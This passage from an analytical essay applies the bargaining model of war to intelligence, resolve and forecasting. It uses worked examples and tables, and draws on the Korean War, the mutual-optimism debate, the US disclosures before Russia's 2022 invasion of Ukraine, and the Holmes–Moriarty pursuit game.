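Resolve is hardest to discover when the leader has not yet made up his mind. In January 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a defensive perimeter that ran from the Aleutian Islands through Japan to the Philippines and left out Korea. According to Petit (2019), the CIA knew shortly before North Korea attacked that the North was stronger than the South and could take Seoul, but an American military response seemed highly improbable. When President Truman intervened that summer, most American politicians were extremely surprised.

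Fearon mentions Korea as a standard example of a war blamed on missing information about an opponent's willingness to fight, but that information may not have existed. Ellis (2026), in *The United States and the Causes of War*, writes that the United States entered quickly because it perceived the invasion as Soviet-backed Communist expansion. That perception was a response to the invasion, so a spy reading Washington's files in May 1950 would have found Acheson's perimeter but not the decision to fight. Mercer (2013), in *Emotion and Strategy in the Korean War*, treats emotion as central to how leaders judge such events. As Robert Farley summarizes the argument, people treat their own emotional reactions as evidence of what they want, much as someone disappointed by a coin toss may learn which side they were hoping for. Leaders may therefore not know how they will react until the event.

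Some of Truman's resolve surely existed beforehand. He had views about aggression and appeasement, and someone who knew him well might have seen a reasonable chance that he would intervene. But that would have been a forecast of his decision, and it could have been wrong.

The margin can be enough to cause a war. Suppose that the rival's leader, once faced with a demand, is equally likely to have a cost of 0 or 0.3. Nobody knows in advance which it will be, including him, so asking him would not help even if he answered honestly. These are the same odds as with a rival that the unreliable agency in the earlier example had flagged as weak. The informed state again offers nothing, and war follows half the time, even though the state now knows everything there is to know about its rival. It would take this gamble whenever the chance that he would give way was above one in four.

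Formal models usually leave out changes in resolve. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) treats resolve as each side's own estimate of what the dispute is worth to it, which new information can change. This fits the Korean case better than a fixed cost would. But the model assumes that neither side receives new private information once escalation begins, whereas Truman's view of the stakes changed when North Korea attacked.

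### A public that rallies when attacked

A public's response to an attack affects both resolve and strength. Fearon lists a population's willingness to fight a long war among the facts that determine who would win, so a public that rallies after an attack can raise its country's chance of winning as well as lower its cost of war. Suppose that before any attack the rival would win with probability 0.3 at a cost of 0.2, which makes war worth 0.1 to it. If an attack united the rival's public, its chance of winning might rise to 0.4 and its cost might fall to 0.1. War would then be worth 0.3 to the rival, and the informed state's value of war would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

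Whether this leads to war depends on who foresees it. If both governments do, the informed state offers 0.3 and the rival accepts. If neither does, the informed state offers 0.1 and the rival accepts, giving up more than it needed to. War comes if the rival's government understands its own people and the informed state does not. The rival then refuses 0.1, and the informed state ends up in a war that goes worse for it than it had calculated.

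Intelligence gathered in peacetime may be a poor guide to a rival's resolve. Citizens may sincerely tell pollsters that they would not fight, then change their minds when foreign troops arrive. A harsh enough demand could also change their minds, even without an invasion. Jervis observes that a public turns against its government more readily for giving up what the country already has than for failing to expand its influence. The informed state would have to know how the rival's public would react to each demand it might make, including demands nobody has yet made.

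### Seeing strength clearly and resolve poorly

The informed state is therefore likely to see its rival's strength more clearly than the rival's resolve. We can work out how this affects the risk of war using a model in which both are hidden at once. The rival's chance of winning is anywhere from 0.15 to 0.45, and its cost of war is anywhere from 0 to 0.3. The two are independent, and all values in each range are equally likely. The informed state's cost is still 0.1, and it makes the best take-it-or-leave-it offer given what it knows.

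| What the informed state knows | Chance of war | Informed state's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither strength nor resolve | 36% | 0.707 |
| Strength only | 33% | 0.733 |
| Resolve only | 22% | 0.715 |
| Both | 0 | 0.844 |

Perfect knowledge of the rival's strength barely reduces the risk of war. The informed state can offer less to weak rivals and more to strong ones, but it still doesn't know their resolve, and at every level of strength it makes an offer that the third of rivals with a cost of war below 0.1 refuse. Perfect knowledge of resolve prevents far more wars, because the informed state is then uncertain only about strength, and that uncertainty gives it reason to make more generous offers.

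But learning the rival's strength raises the informed state's payoff by 0.026, while learning the rival's resolve raises it by only 0.007. A state that could learn only one would therefore choose strength, which is also usually easier to learn. In this example, however, learning about strength does little to prevent war.

Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that states account for whatever they can both observe when they bargain, so the wars that still happen come largely from what they could not observe. If satellites and AI make armies easier to assess, a larger share of the remaining wars should start because states misjudge each other's resolve.

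But better knowledge of resolve would not always have kept the peace. Jervis argues that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have gone to war much earlier, while the military balance still favoured them.

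## Disagreement about who would win when one side forecasts better

So far we have assumed that the rival judges its chances in a war correctly. Governments often misjudge them, and the historian Geoffrey Blainey made such errors central to his explanation of war. He wrote, in a line Fearon quotes, that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". If both sides expect to do well by fighting, neither will concede what the other demands.

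The two sides can disagree about who would win even if only one of them is mistaken. Suppose the informed state rightly expects to win with probability 0.7, while the rival believes its own chance is 0.6. Each side's cost of war is 0.1. The informed state then expects 0.6 from war, and the rival expects 0.5. These add up to 1.1, but the disputed good is worth only 1, so no division gives both sides as much as they expect from fighting. Even if the informed state knows exactly what the rival believes and would accept, it would not concede the 0.5 the rival requires, because that would leave it with 0.5 rather than the 0.6 it expects from war.

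The bargaining range disappears whenever the two sides' estimates differ by more than the combined costs of war. Here the estimates differ by 0.3 and the costs total 0.2. Better intelligence can create such a gap. If the informed state had underestimated its chance of winning at 0.5, both sides would have accepted any division that gave it between 0.4 and 0.5. Once its analysts correct the estimate to 0.7, no division is acceptable to both.

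Some evidence suggests that such gaps matter in practice. Bas and Schub studied secret alliances, which make a state stronger than its opponent realises. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, they concluded that bargaining fails when a state's secret capabilities exceed what its opponent expects.

### Can rational states disagree?

Blainey blamed disagreement about who would win on nationalism, wishful moods and leaders who surround themselves with yes-men. Fearon adds two other causes. War is complicated, so analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions, and each side has secrets. Under the strict definition of rationality that Fearon takes from the economist John Harsanyi, only secrets can explain the disagreement, because fully rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate.

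Differences in how the two sides analyse information may matter more when one side uses AI. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a conflict between humans and AI systems. He expects them to disagree about who would win, partly because they may analyse information in very different ways. A government that relies on an AI forecast could similarly disagree with one that relies on its generals, even if both had read the same files.

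Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argued that secrets cannot sustain the disagreement either. In their opening example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. A 4 would beat half of Bob's possible rolls, but Bob will not play with a 3 or less, so Alice's 4 cannot win when he agrees to play. His 4 cannot win either, for the same reason. Once both have ruled out playing a 4, a 5 can at best tie, and after that a 6 can only tie with another 6, so neither of them plays, whatever they roll.

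Their theorem about war has the same logic and needs six premises:

- Before learning any secrets, both states hold the same beliefs, which economists call a common prior.
- Each state draws every conclusion its information supports, including conclusions from the absence of news.
- When war is about to start, both states know it.
- War happens only if both stand firm, so either can choose a settlement instead.
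- The terms of the settlement may depend on how strong the states really are, but not on threats or on who backed down.
- War costs both sides something, and a settlement wastes nothing.

Suppose war happened in some circumstances. In each of them, both states would have to expect at least as much from war, after subtracting its costs, as from the settlement. Since both know when war is coming, the same must hold when each state averages over exactly those circumstances. But the two states' true chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their shares in the settlement. After subtracting the costs of war, the states get less in total from war than from the settlement, so they cannot both do at least as well by fighting. There are therefore no circumstances in which war happens.

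The theorem still holds if leaders are irrational in some ways, such as ignoring bad news, but it can fail if the states start with different priors. In *The Common Priors Assumption*, Smith and Stam (2006) defended models of war that allow different priors against criticism from Fey and Ramsay (2006). A common prior seems most doubtful when weapons are new, since neither side has seen them used in a war.

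### The objection that one side can impose peace

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, attacked Fey and Ramsay's premise that either state alone can impose a settlement. Suppose each side would win half the time at a cost of 1/4, so that war is worth 1/4 to each, and the settlement gives the first state 4/5 and the second 1/5. The second state would rather fight, because 1/5 is less than 1/4. Under Fey and Ramsay's rules, however, the first state prevents war by choosing to negotiate, so peace does not depend on what either side believes.

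Fey and Ramsay imagined a hotline between the two capitals and argued that if both sides knew war was coming, one would call with an offer the other would accept. Slantchev and Tarar modeled such a hotline and found that the state satisfied with the status quo never concedes anything and just keeps the other side talking. They argue that a realistic model must let a dissatisfied state end the talks by attacking.

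In the paper's own model, one side knows the true balance of power. In the terms used here, suppose the informed state's chance of winning is either 0.7 or 0.4. It knows which, but the rival thinks the two equally likely. This time the rival makes the offer. It could concede 0.6, which the informed state would accept in either case, and keep 0.4. Or it could concede 0.3, which the informed state would accept only if its chance of winning is 0.4. The rival would then have an even chance of keeping 0.7 or fighting a war worth 0.2 to it, an average of 0.45. Since this is more than 0.4, the rival makes the smaller offer, and the informed state goes to war if its chance of winning is 0.7.

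Slantchev and Tarar call this war by mutual optimism. Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, replied that the claim is true by definition, because Slantchev and Tarar call the uninformed side optimistic exactly when it makes a risky offer. Fey and Ramsay also pointed out that, under this definition, more optimism means less war. A rival that sees only a one-in-ten chance that the figure is 0.7 also concedes 0.3, but if its beliefs are sound, it fights only one time in ten. A state that knows the true odds is not optimistic in their sense.

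When only one side forecasts accurately, the dispute is largely about terminology, since both camps accept that one side's misjudgement can lead to war. In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019), Fey and Ramsay modelled a war that either side can start and found that one optimistic side is enough to create a risk of it. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), they had compared this to a shared office with the light on, where two people may be inside but one could have switched it on.

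They also proved that in any situation where both sides are optimistic, even one in which they keep the peace, giving one side full information leads to war.

One of their examples shows how this can happen. Two countries are each equally likely to have poison gas, only gas masks, or neither, and each knows only what it has itself. A country with gas wins 90% of the time against one with neither but 30% of the time against one with masks, and every other pairing is even. They split the prize equally unless one attacks. If war does little enough damage, countries with gas attack and the others do not, so war occurs in five of the nine possible pairings. Two countries with masks each expect to win 57% of the time but stay at peace. Each reasons that its choice matters only if the other is not attacking, which means the other has no gas, so masks give no advantage.

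If one country learns what the other has, war occurs in seven of the nine pairings instead of five. When the informed country has gas, it no longer attacks opponents with masks, since it would probably lose. Its restraint therefore no longer shows that it lacks gas, and an opponent with masks now finds it worthwhile to attack. The informed country might avoid some of these wars by offering more than half, but the example does not allow such offers.

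### Readiness to fight as evidence

A rival that knows it forecasts worse has good reason to defer. If the informed state has seen everything the rival has seen and more, the rival's estimate of 0.4 adds no information, and the rival should adopt the informed state's estimate once it learns that estimate is 0.7. A deal becomes possible even if the rival moves only to 0.5. The only split both sides would then accept is 60–40 in the informed state's favour, but any further movement toward 0.7 makes other splits acceptable too.

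The rival sees a demand or a mobilisation, not the estimate behind it. Slantchev and Tarar explain the difficulty by comparing war with a bet that two people seal with a handshake. Someone who offers a hand must think the odds are good, because the other person might take it, and so the offer makes the other person more cautious. In a crisis, however, a weak state may threaten war in the hope of winning concessions in return for backing down. As with displays of resolve, the rival can therefore treat a show of confidence as evidence of knowledge only if a bluffer would find it too risky.

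Less informed bargainers may not defer in any case. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) analysed 1,600 trials in which AI agents haggled over a price. When both sides knew each other's limits, only 5–7% of opening offers went beyond what the other could accept. Among agents that did not know the other's limit, 66% of buyers and 71% of sellers opened with such an offer. Informed agents conceded more to these opponents than to informed ones, and their final offers were less favourable to themselves. The comparison with war is imperfect because these agents were ignorant of the other side's limits rather than of their own prospects, and because a failed sale does far less harm than a war.

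### What a low offer reveals

Suppose now that the informed state makes the offer, while the rival still thinks 0.7 and 0.4 equally likely. If the forecast is 0.7, war is worth only 0.2 to the rival, so the informed state would like to offer 0.2. If it is 0.4, the rival would need 0.5. The rival cannot tell whether an offer of 0.2 means that the rival is weak or that the informed state is greedy.

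If the rival always accepted 0.2, a state with the bad forecast would offer it too, and keep 0.8 instead of 0.5. To deter this bluff, the rival has to refuse often enough. A bluffing state gets 0.8 if the rival accepts and a war worth 0.3 if it refuses, so it gains nothing by bluffing if the rival accepts at most 40% of the time. Only a state with the good forecast then offers 0.2. The rival knows this and still refuses 60% of the time, which leaves it no worse off because war is also worth 0.2 to it.

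The informed state can avoid war by offering 0.35 whatever its forecast, which the rival accepts because war is worth 0.35 to it on average. This arrangement is fragile because a state with a favorable forecast has less to lose from a refusal. It is therefore more willing to demand more, and the rival has reason to take the harsher demand as a sign of strength. Fey and Ramsay regard this incentive as the fundamental cause of war in the bargaining model when both sides have private information.

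| Who has the forecast | Chance of war | Informed state's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| The informed state, which cannot prove it | 30% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| The informed state, which can prove it | 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

If a state cannot prove its forecast of who would win, and the rival knows it has one, the state does worse than it would with no forecast. Here the forecast lowers its payoff by 0.06, whereas knowing the rival's cost of war raised it by 0.117 in the earlier example. The loss grows with the gap between the two possible forecasts, because a wider gap makes the rival refuse more often. The rival's rate of refusal is that gap divided by the sum of the gap and both sides' costs of war, which here is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

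A rival that could investigate for itself might do better. *Bargaining and Information Acquisition* (Chatterjee, Dong and Hoshino, 2025) models a sale in which the seller knows whether the item is worth a lot or a little to the buyer, but the buyer doesn't. After seeing the price, the buyer can pay for a test that either confirms the high value or reveals nothing. As the test becomes very cheap, the buyer gets all the gains from trade without ever using it, because the possibility of a test is enough to restrain the seller.

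This result probably does not carry over to forecasts of who would win. Gibilisco and colleagues note that Chatterjee and colleagues give an example in which the main results fail under common values, and military strength is a common value. The result is more relevant when a state knows better than its rival how much a war would hurt the rival. In Gibilisco and colleagues' own model, a state can secretly study its own strength before it receives an offer. War is most likely when this study is moderately expensive, because the other side then cannot tell whether the state has done it. Making the study somewhat cheaper could therefore raise the risk of war if it had previously been too expensive to attempt.

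Real settlements also have many clauses, and the better forecaster knows more about how each would work out. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) study a proposer who picks one of several policies and a responder who may be unable to evaluate it. In their main example, the proposer has eight policies to choose from, and the responder can evaluate the proposal only one time in four. About 84% of proposals would benefit both sides, but only 34% pass. The responder is right to be wary, because the proposer would exploit a more trusting one.

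When a proposer is better at finding workable policies, both sides can end up worse off, because the responder has more reason to suspect a trick. By the same logic, a government whose AI can search through thousands of draft treaties might find it harder to get a good one accepted. In this model, refusing a proposal preserves the status quo, so the two sides miss an agreement rather than go to war.

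### Making a forecast believable

In the example with two possible forecasts, a state with the good forecast expects 0.68 when it cannot prove its forecast and 0.8 when it can. It would therefore stage a demonstration that gave away some of its military advantage, but only if this lowered its chance of winning by less than 0.12. Japan could not have used its 1904 war plan this way, because the plan depended on secrecy. Demonstrations work best for weapons that remain effective after the enemy has seen them. Showing a rival photographs of its own hidden depots might convince it, but the rival could then move the depots, and the disclosure might endanger the source.

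When the two sides disagree because they reason differently, they could agree on a shared model, such as a joint war game or simulation, and each enter its own data. Goldstein proposes something similar for humans and AI systems, which is to measure better what AI can do and to design AI that analyses information much as humans do. A shared model is less useful when the disagreement comes from secret information, because each government would have reason to enter flattering figures and leave out the weapons it most wanted to hide.

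A track record can show that a forecaster is skilled. Suppose a rival thinks it equally likely that the other side's forecasts are right 90% of the time or only 60%. After seeing nine out of ten forecasts prove correct, the rival should be about 91% sure of the higher figure. But the record would have to consist of forecasts about similar questions, and predicting when an army will attack is different from predicting whether it will win. Major wars are also too rare for a long record to build up quickly.

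A government that forecasts very well can still lie about its latest forecast. A forecast would be more believable if the government had deposited it under seal with a third party before the dispute began, when it had little reason to slant it. But an old forecast may no longer be accurate.

A third party could examine both sides' secrets and announce only its estimate of who would win. This would keep the evidence secret, but both governments would have to trust the third party with their war plans. The rival would also have to believe that it did not care who got the better deal, because an ally of the informed state would have much the same reason to exaggerate as the informed state.

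Ali and colleagues suggest making the responder better able to judge for itself. They think American senators might have been less suspicious of the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 if President Wilson had involved them in designing it. An informed state could similarly invite the rival's own officers and economists to work through the forecast and help draft the terms. It could also offer a choice of settlements. In Ali and colleagues' model, offering a choice helps both sides if the range of options is broad enough, but a narrow range can make acceptance less likely than a single proposal would.

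## Uncertainty about whether one side has superior intelligence

A government seldom knows whether a foreign power is reading its telegrams. This is an example of higher-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what the other side knows, or about what it thinks your side knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose instructor is going to be late. Every student may know this while thinking that nobody else does. If one of them says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

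A state's intelligence advantage is secret if its rival does not know about it, and suspected if the rival thinks the state may have one. The advantage is acknowledged if it is common knowledge, meaning that the rival knows about it, the state knows that the rival knows, and so on.

### Bluffing against a state that may know better

If refusing an offer means war, a rival that knows its own value of war accepts any offer at least as good as fighting, so these distinctions don't affect its decision. They matter when refusing might bring a better offer.

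Suppose, as before, that one state would win a war with probability 0.7 at a cost of 0.1. Its rival's cost of war is 0.2, so the rival's reservation point is 0.1. The state opens by offering 0.1. The rival can accept, or it can spend 0.02 on mobilising its army and claim that it would fight rather than accept less than 0.2. A state that cannot see through the claim raises its offer to 0.2. An informed state repeats its offer of 0.1. There is then a 10% chance that an incident starts a war during the tense weeks that follow. Otherwise, the rival accepts the offer.

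| Situation | What the rival does | Chance of war | Other state's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advantage, and the rival knows it | Bluffs and gets 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Secret advantage | Bluffs and backs down | 10% | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| Acknowledged advantage | Accepts 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| No advantage, but the rival thinks there is one | Accepts 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

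The secret advantage is the only one of these situations that can end in war. An uninformed state would have given in to the rival's bluff, but the informed state rightly holds firm, and the rival thinks it is pretending and will soon give in. Both would do better if the rival knew that the state was informed.

When the rival only suspects that the other state has superior intelligence, it bluffs unless it thinks there is at least an 80% chance that the other state can detect the bluff. The informed state can sometimes prevent the bluff by offering more. If the rival puts the chance at 75%, an offer of 0.12 is enough, provided that an uninformed state would have opened with the same offer, so that the rival learns nothing from it. At 50%, the informed state would have to offer more than 0.15, and it does better to offer 0.1 and let the rival mobilise.

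Feinberg and Skrzypacz studied suspected advantages by modeling a sale in which the seller makes repeated offers and may or may not know what the buyer would pay. Once the buyer is sure that the seller knows, they trade as if the buyer's value were public. An uninformed seller is therefore tempted to hold out for a high price to seem informed. This gives the buyer reason to resist high prices for a while, so agreement can take time even when offers come quickly. The delay disappears if the buyer does not suspect that the seller might know the buyer's value. In a crisis between states, such a delay gives incidents time to happen. An extra round of talks does not necessarily help either. Chadefaux's *What the Enemy Knows* describes a two-round bargaining game that has no peaceful equilibrium.

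In the last row of the table, the rival makes the opposite mistake and loses 0.08, but there is no war. Here a reputation for good intelligence is worth as much to the other state as the intelligence itself, but the reputation is easy to lose. If the rival's reservation point had been 0.15, the offer of 0.1 would have shown that the other state was guessing. A state that relies on its reputation does better to let the rival speak first, because a rival that thinks its instructions have already been read sees little point in lying about them. Interrogators use the same tactic when they put a thick file on the table and tell a suspect that his accomplice has confessed.

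### An offer that betrays its source

Even if both sides gain from an acknowledged advantage, governments hide their ability to read a rival's secrets because a rival that learns of the leak can stop it. The informed state may still reveal the leak by making offers that are too accurate.

Suppose the rival initially believes there is a 5% chance that the other state is reading its instructions. A state that was guessing would be equally likely to make any of the twenty offers from 0.01 to 0.20, in steps of 0.01. A state that had read the instructions would offer exactly the 0.10 they allow. After receiving an offer of 0.10, the rival should raise its estimate from 5% to about 51%. If the next negotiation goes the same way, the estimate should rise to about 95%.

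The informed state can protect its source by making only offers that an ignorant state might make. In the earlier example, where the rival's cost of war was anywhere from 0 to 0.3, it could offer 0.2, an ignorant state's best offer, to every rival that would accept it, and 0.3 to the tougher ones, which could attribute the larger offer to caution. No rival would fight, but the informed state would get 0.767 on average instead of the 0.85 it could get from exact offers. It would therefore give up 0.083 of the 0.117 that its intelligence is worth, and the rival would gain that 0.083.

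If a single exact offer would expose the source, the informed state should save that offer for the last negotiation or for an exceptionally valuable prize. With ten ordinary negotiations still to come, making the exact offer now would be worthwhile only if the current prize were worth more than five times an ordinary one.

A side is less likely to reveal its intelligence by acting on it if its actions have another plausible explanation. In the Second World War, the British sometimes sent a spotter plane over an enemy convoy they had located by codebreaking, so that the convoy's crews would think the plane had found them. Similarly, in Washington in 1921, Hughes had announced the 10:6 ratio before Yardley's bureau read Tokyo's fallback positions, so when he refused to move from it, he appeared to be keeping to his original proposal.

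A state that discovers espionage does not always crack down on it. In *Spies in a Barrel*, a formal model by bin Oslan and Johnson (2024), spies moderate their activity to make discovery less likely, and the host state intervenes only when espionage exceeds a tacitly agreed level. But a rival that tolerates some spying may still change its codes, which is enough to end the spying side's advantage.

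### When nobody can tell whether a state knows its own strength

Gibilisco and colleagues model a state, the receiver, that may not know its own strength. The receiver can spend resources to find out privately, for instance through a secret exercise or a weapons test. The proposer then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing whether the receiver investigated or what it found. Russia used its 1999 Zapad exercises partly to judge how aggressive its foreign policy should be, and American administrations privately assessed the political costs of war before fighting Iraq in 1991 and 2003.

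If the proposer thinks the receiver has not learned its strength, it offers exactly what war is worth to the receiver on average. But this offer also gives the receiver the most reason to learn, because a state that is indifferent between accepting and fighting is the most likely to change its mind when it learns something new.

The outcome then depends on how uncertain the receiver's strength is compared with the cost of war. In the earlier example of hidden strength, where the receiver's chance of winning is anywhere from 0.15 to 0.45, the proposer's best offer is 0.25 to a receiver that knows its strength but only 0.15 to one that has not learned it.

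The receiver always learns if learning costs almost nothing and never learns if it costs more than 0.0375. At costs between these levels, neither side can settle on a predictable course. If the proposer expected no learning, it would offer 0.15, and the receiver would then want to learn. If the proposer expected learning, it would offer 0.25, and learning would no longer be worth its cost to the receiver. In equilibrium, the receiver learns some of the time, and the proposer offers an amount between 0.15 and 0.25.

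| Cost of learning | Offer | Chance that the receiver learns | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.004 | 0.25 | 100% | 17% |
| 0.02 | 0.19 | 83% | 30% |
| Just under 0.0375 | just over 0.15 | 75% | 37% |
| Above 0.0375 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

As learning becomes harder, the receiver learns less often, yet war becomes more likely until learning stops altogether. The receiver will make the extra effort to learn only if the offer leaves it closer to indifferent between accepting and rejecting it, so the offer has to get worse. The worse offers cause more wars than the less frequent learning prevents.

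A different kind of accident occurs when uncertainty is large, meaning that the spread is more than twice the combined costs of war. The proposer then stops trying to satisfy the strongest receivers and offers less to a receiver that has learned its strength than to one that has not. A receiver that has not learned its strength always refuses the lower offer, although it would have accepted a slightly better one that the proposer would gladly have made.

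One of the paper's examples has combined costs of 0.125 and a spread of 0.875. When learning costs less than about 0.03, the receiver always learns and the chance of war is 74%. Just above that cost, the receiver learns only 77% of the time, but the proposer still makes the low offer. The chance of war rises to 80% because some of the receivers who don't learn would have discovered that they were weak and accepted. As the cost rises further, the proposer makes the better offer more often and the chance of war falls to 39%. Above about 0.11, nobody learns and there is no war.

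Gibilisco and colleagues also found that greater uncertainty can make war less likely, because it prompts the receiver to learn. This requires uncertainty to be already large, learning to be moderately costly, and the hidden factor to be at least partly resolve. If the hidden factor is purely military strength, greater uncertainty never lowers the risk of war.

In the model, the receiver studies its own army and neither side spies on the other, so it bears on spying only by analogy. A state that spies can also tailor its offer to what it learns, whereas the receiver can only accept or refuse. The percentages therefore don't apply to espionage. But it may also be true of spying that an offer suited to a well-informed opponent can be wrong for an ignorant one, and that a state unsure which it faces will sometimes make the wrong offer. When uncertainty is small, a receiver known to have learned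 its own strength gets a better offer, so it has reason to publicise its exercises while hiding the results.

Fey's model is closer to the situation of a state that spies. In it, an uncertain side receives a limited number of unreliable signals about relative strength. These signals can raise the risk of war because they change what that side expects from a war and therefore what it demands.

### The disclosures before Russia invaded Ukraine

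In the winter of 2021–22 the United States and Britain told Russia and the world what they knew about Russian plans to invade Ukraine, a kind of disclosure that intelligence agencies usually avoid. In *Out of the Shadows*, a study for the US Army War College, Jones (2026) traces the decision to a White House briefing in mid-October 2021. Intercepts, human sources and satellite images pointed to an invasion on several fronts, with Kyiv falling within days and a pro-Russian government replacing President Zelensky.

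Putin heard about it before the public did. In early November Biden sent the CIA director, William Burns, to Moscow, where he told Putin by telephone that Washington was watching the build-up and what an invasion would cost Russia. From December the disclosures became public:

- On 3 December the Washington Post published a declassified map and an estimate that Russia might use up to 175,000 troops.
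- On 14 January the Pentagon said that Russia had operatives in place to stage an attack on its own side in eastern Ukraine.
- On 20 January Washington named four Ukrainian officials who it said were working for Russia.
- On 3 February it described a planned propaganda film that, according to Brookings' *Preempting Putin*, was to use corpses and actors playing the bereaved.

The agencies decided what they could release and withheld how they had learned it. Commercial satellite images let anyone check the build-up without access to a secret source. But Jones points out that each declassified report identifies a person or organisation that the United States is watching, which helps the other side improve its security.

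Protecting sources also made the warnings harder to believe. In November Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, briefed NATO's ambassadors. French and German officials replied that Russia would struggle to occupy Ukraine with the forces it had there. They were right about that, but wrong to doubt that Putin would try. Others thought the build-up was an exercise or a bluff, and the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 made the allies more skeptical. They asked for more proof. Washington gave them some but held back most of its raw intelligence for fear of leaks, and France and Germany remained unconvinced. The Ukrainian foreign minister also asked for details and got none. After a month of briefings, the allies agreed to plan for an invasion, though they still disagreed about whether Russia would invade.

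Huminski (2023), in *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence*, credits the disclosures with helping to hold NATO together, and Burns has said much the same. Their effect is hard to separate from that of the invasion, which did more than any briefing to convince doubters. But the disclosures gave the allies time to prepare sanctions and military aid. Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024), in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, caution that intelligence becomes a significant advantage only if those who receive it see its value and use it.

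A person familiar with the planning told Stars and Stripes (2022) that the disclosures were meant more to make people sceptical if Russia staged a pretext than to make them believe the warnings. Jones thinks the disclosures probably disrupted and delayed Russian plans. Nobody can say whether Russia would have released the film if Washington had kept quiet about it.

They did not prevent the war. "We wish it were a deterrence victory, not an intelligence victory," a Ukrainian official told The Independent. In the worked example above, an acknowledged advantage prevents a crisis because the rival was bluffing and sees that the bluff will fail, but Putin was not bluffing, at least by February. A false pretext works only if nobody knows it is false, but 175,000 soldiers can cross a border even when they are expected.

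The disclosures also did little to change Putin's expectations of a war. He thought that his army would win quickly, that Russia's reserves would see it through sanctions, and that its gas would keep Europe divided. Biden had ruled out sending American troops. Burns came home believing that Putin had already decided to go to war because he saw his chance to control Ukraine slipping away. The officials who spoke to The Intercept dated the decision much later. If Burns was right about the motive, Putin faced a commitment problem that more disclosure of his plans would not have solved.

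Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States had detailed knowledge of the invasion plan, but American generals made much the same mistake as Putin and expected Kyiv to fall. If they had known how well Ukraine would fight, telling Putin might have done more to deter him than publicizing his plans did, but he would have had good reason to dismiss the warning as a bluff.

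## Forecasting a rival that knows it is being forecast

In February 2022, US officials announced that Russia was planning a propaganda film, hoping this would make the film useless. A forecast is self-defeating if it turns out false because people learn of it, and self-fulfilling if it turns out true for that reason. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives everyday examples. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it. A website that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely.

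A rival that can guess what the informed state expects may be able to do something else, even without hearing the forecast.

### Holmes and Moriarty

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it predicted. He illustrated the problem with a chase from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent. Professor Moriarty, who means to kill him, can follow in a faster train, and the only stop before Dover is Canterbury. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, he will go there too, so Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work that out and stop at Canterbury, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end.

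Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann later solved this as a matching game, in which one player wants the two choices to be the same and the other wants them to differ. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, quotes the values they gave each outcome for Moriarty, which Holmes wants to keep as low as possible:

| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
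| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty gets off at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Suppose Holmes goes to Dover with probability *h*. Moriarty then expects 100*h* from Dover and 100(1 − *h*) − 50*h* = 100 − 150*h* from Canterbury. Both are worth 40 when *h* is 0.4. At any other value of *h*, one of them is worth more than 40 to Moriarty, so Holmes can do no better. By similar reasoning, Moriarty should go to Dover with probability 0.6. If both use these probabilities, Moriarty catches Holmes 48% of the time.

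Even if Moriarty reasons perfectly and knows Holmes's odds exactly, he will average only 40. If he could see which station Holmes had drawn, he would get 100 every time. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that Holmes was already 48% dead when his train pulled out. Carter objects that Holmes will end the day either alive or dead, and that the odds only describe what to expect beforehand.

Even a small leak about a rival's random choice is valuable. Suppose the rival picks one of ten beaches at random for a landing, and the informed state can defend only one. However well it understands the rival, it has a 10% chance of choosing the right beach. If it learns whether the beach is in the northern or southern half, the chance doubles to 20%. A second well-chosen yes-or-no fact raises it to 40%, a third to 80%, and a fourth identifies the beach. In *Adversarial Leakage in Games*, Alon, Emek and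 colleagues prove a general version for contests that end in either success or failure. If a player can guarantee itself a 90% chance of success by choosing at random, an opponent that knows the probabilities it uses and learns one well-chosen yes-or-no fact about the choice can cut that to 81% or less.

The informed state cannot predict what a rival will do if the rival chooses at random, so it has to observe the choice. The economist Schelling (1980) points out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that the rival must hide the mechanism it uses to choose, the way it records and communicates the result, and any advance preparations. A general can pick a beach by rolling a die, but his staff must still issue maps and load ships for that beach.

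### A rival that always does the opposite

Scriven argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that some people would be unpredictable even without using a random device. He imagined someone who cares more about escaping prediction than about which option he takes, knows everything the forecaster knows about him, and has time to work out what it implies. If that information implied that he would turn left, he would discover this and turn right, so the information cannot support a correct forecast. If the forecaster reversed the prediction to allow for this, the person would work through that step too and do the opposite of the final prediction.

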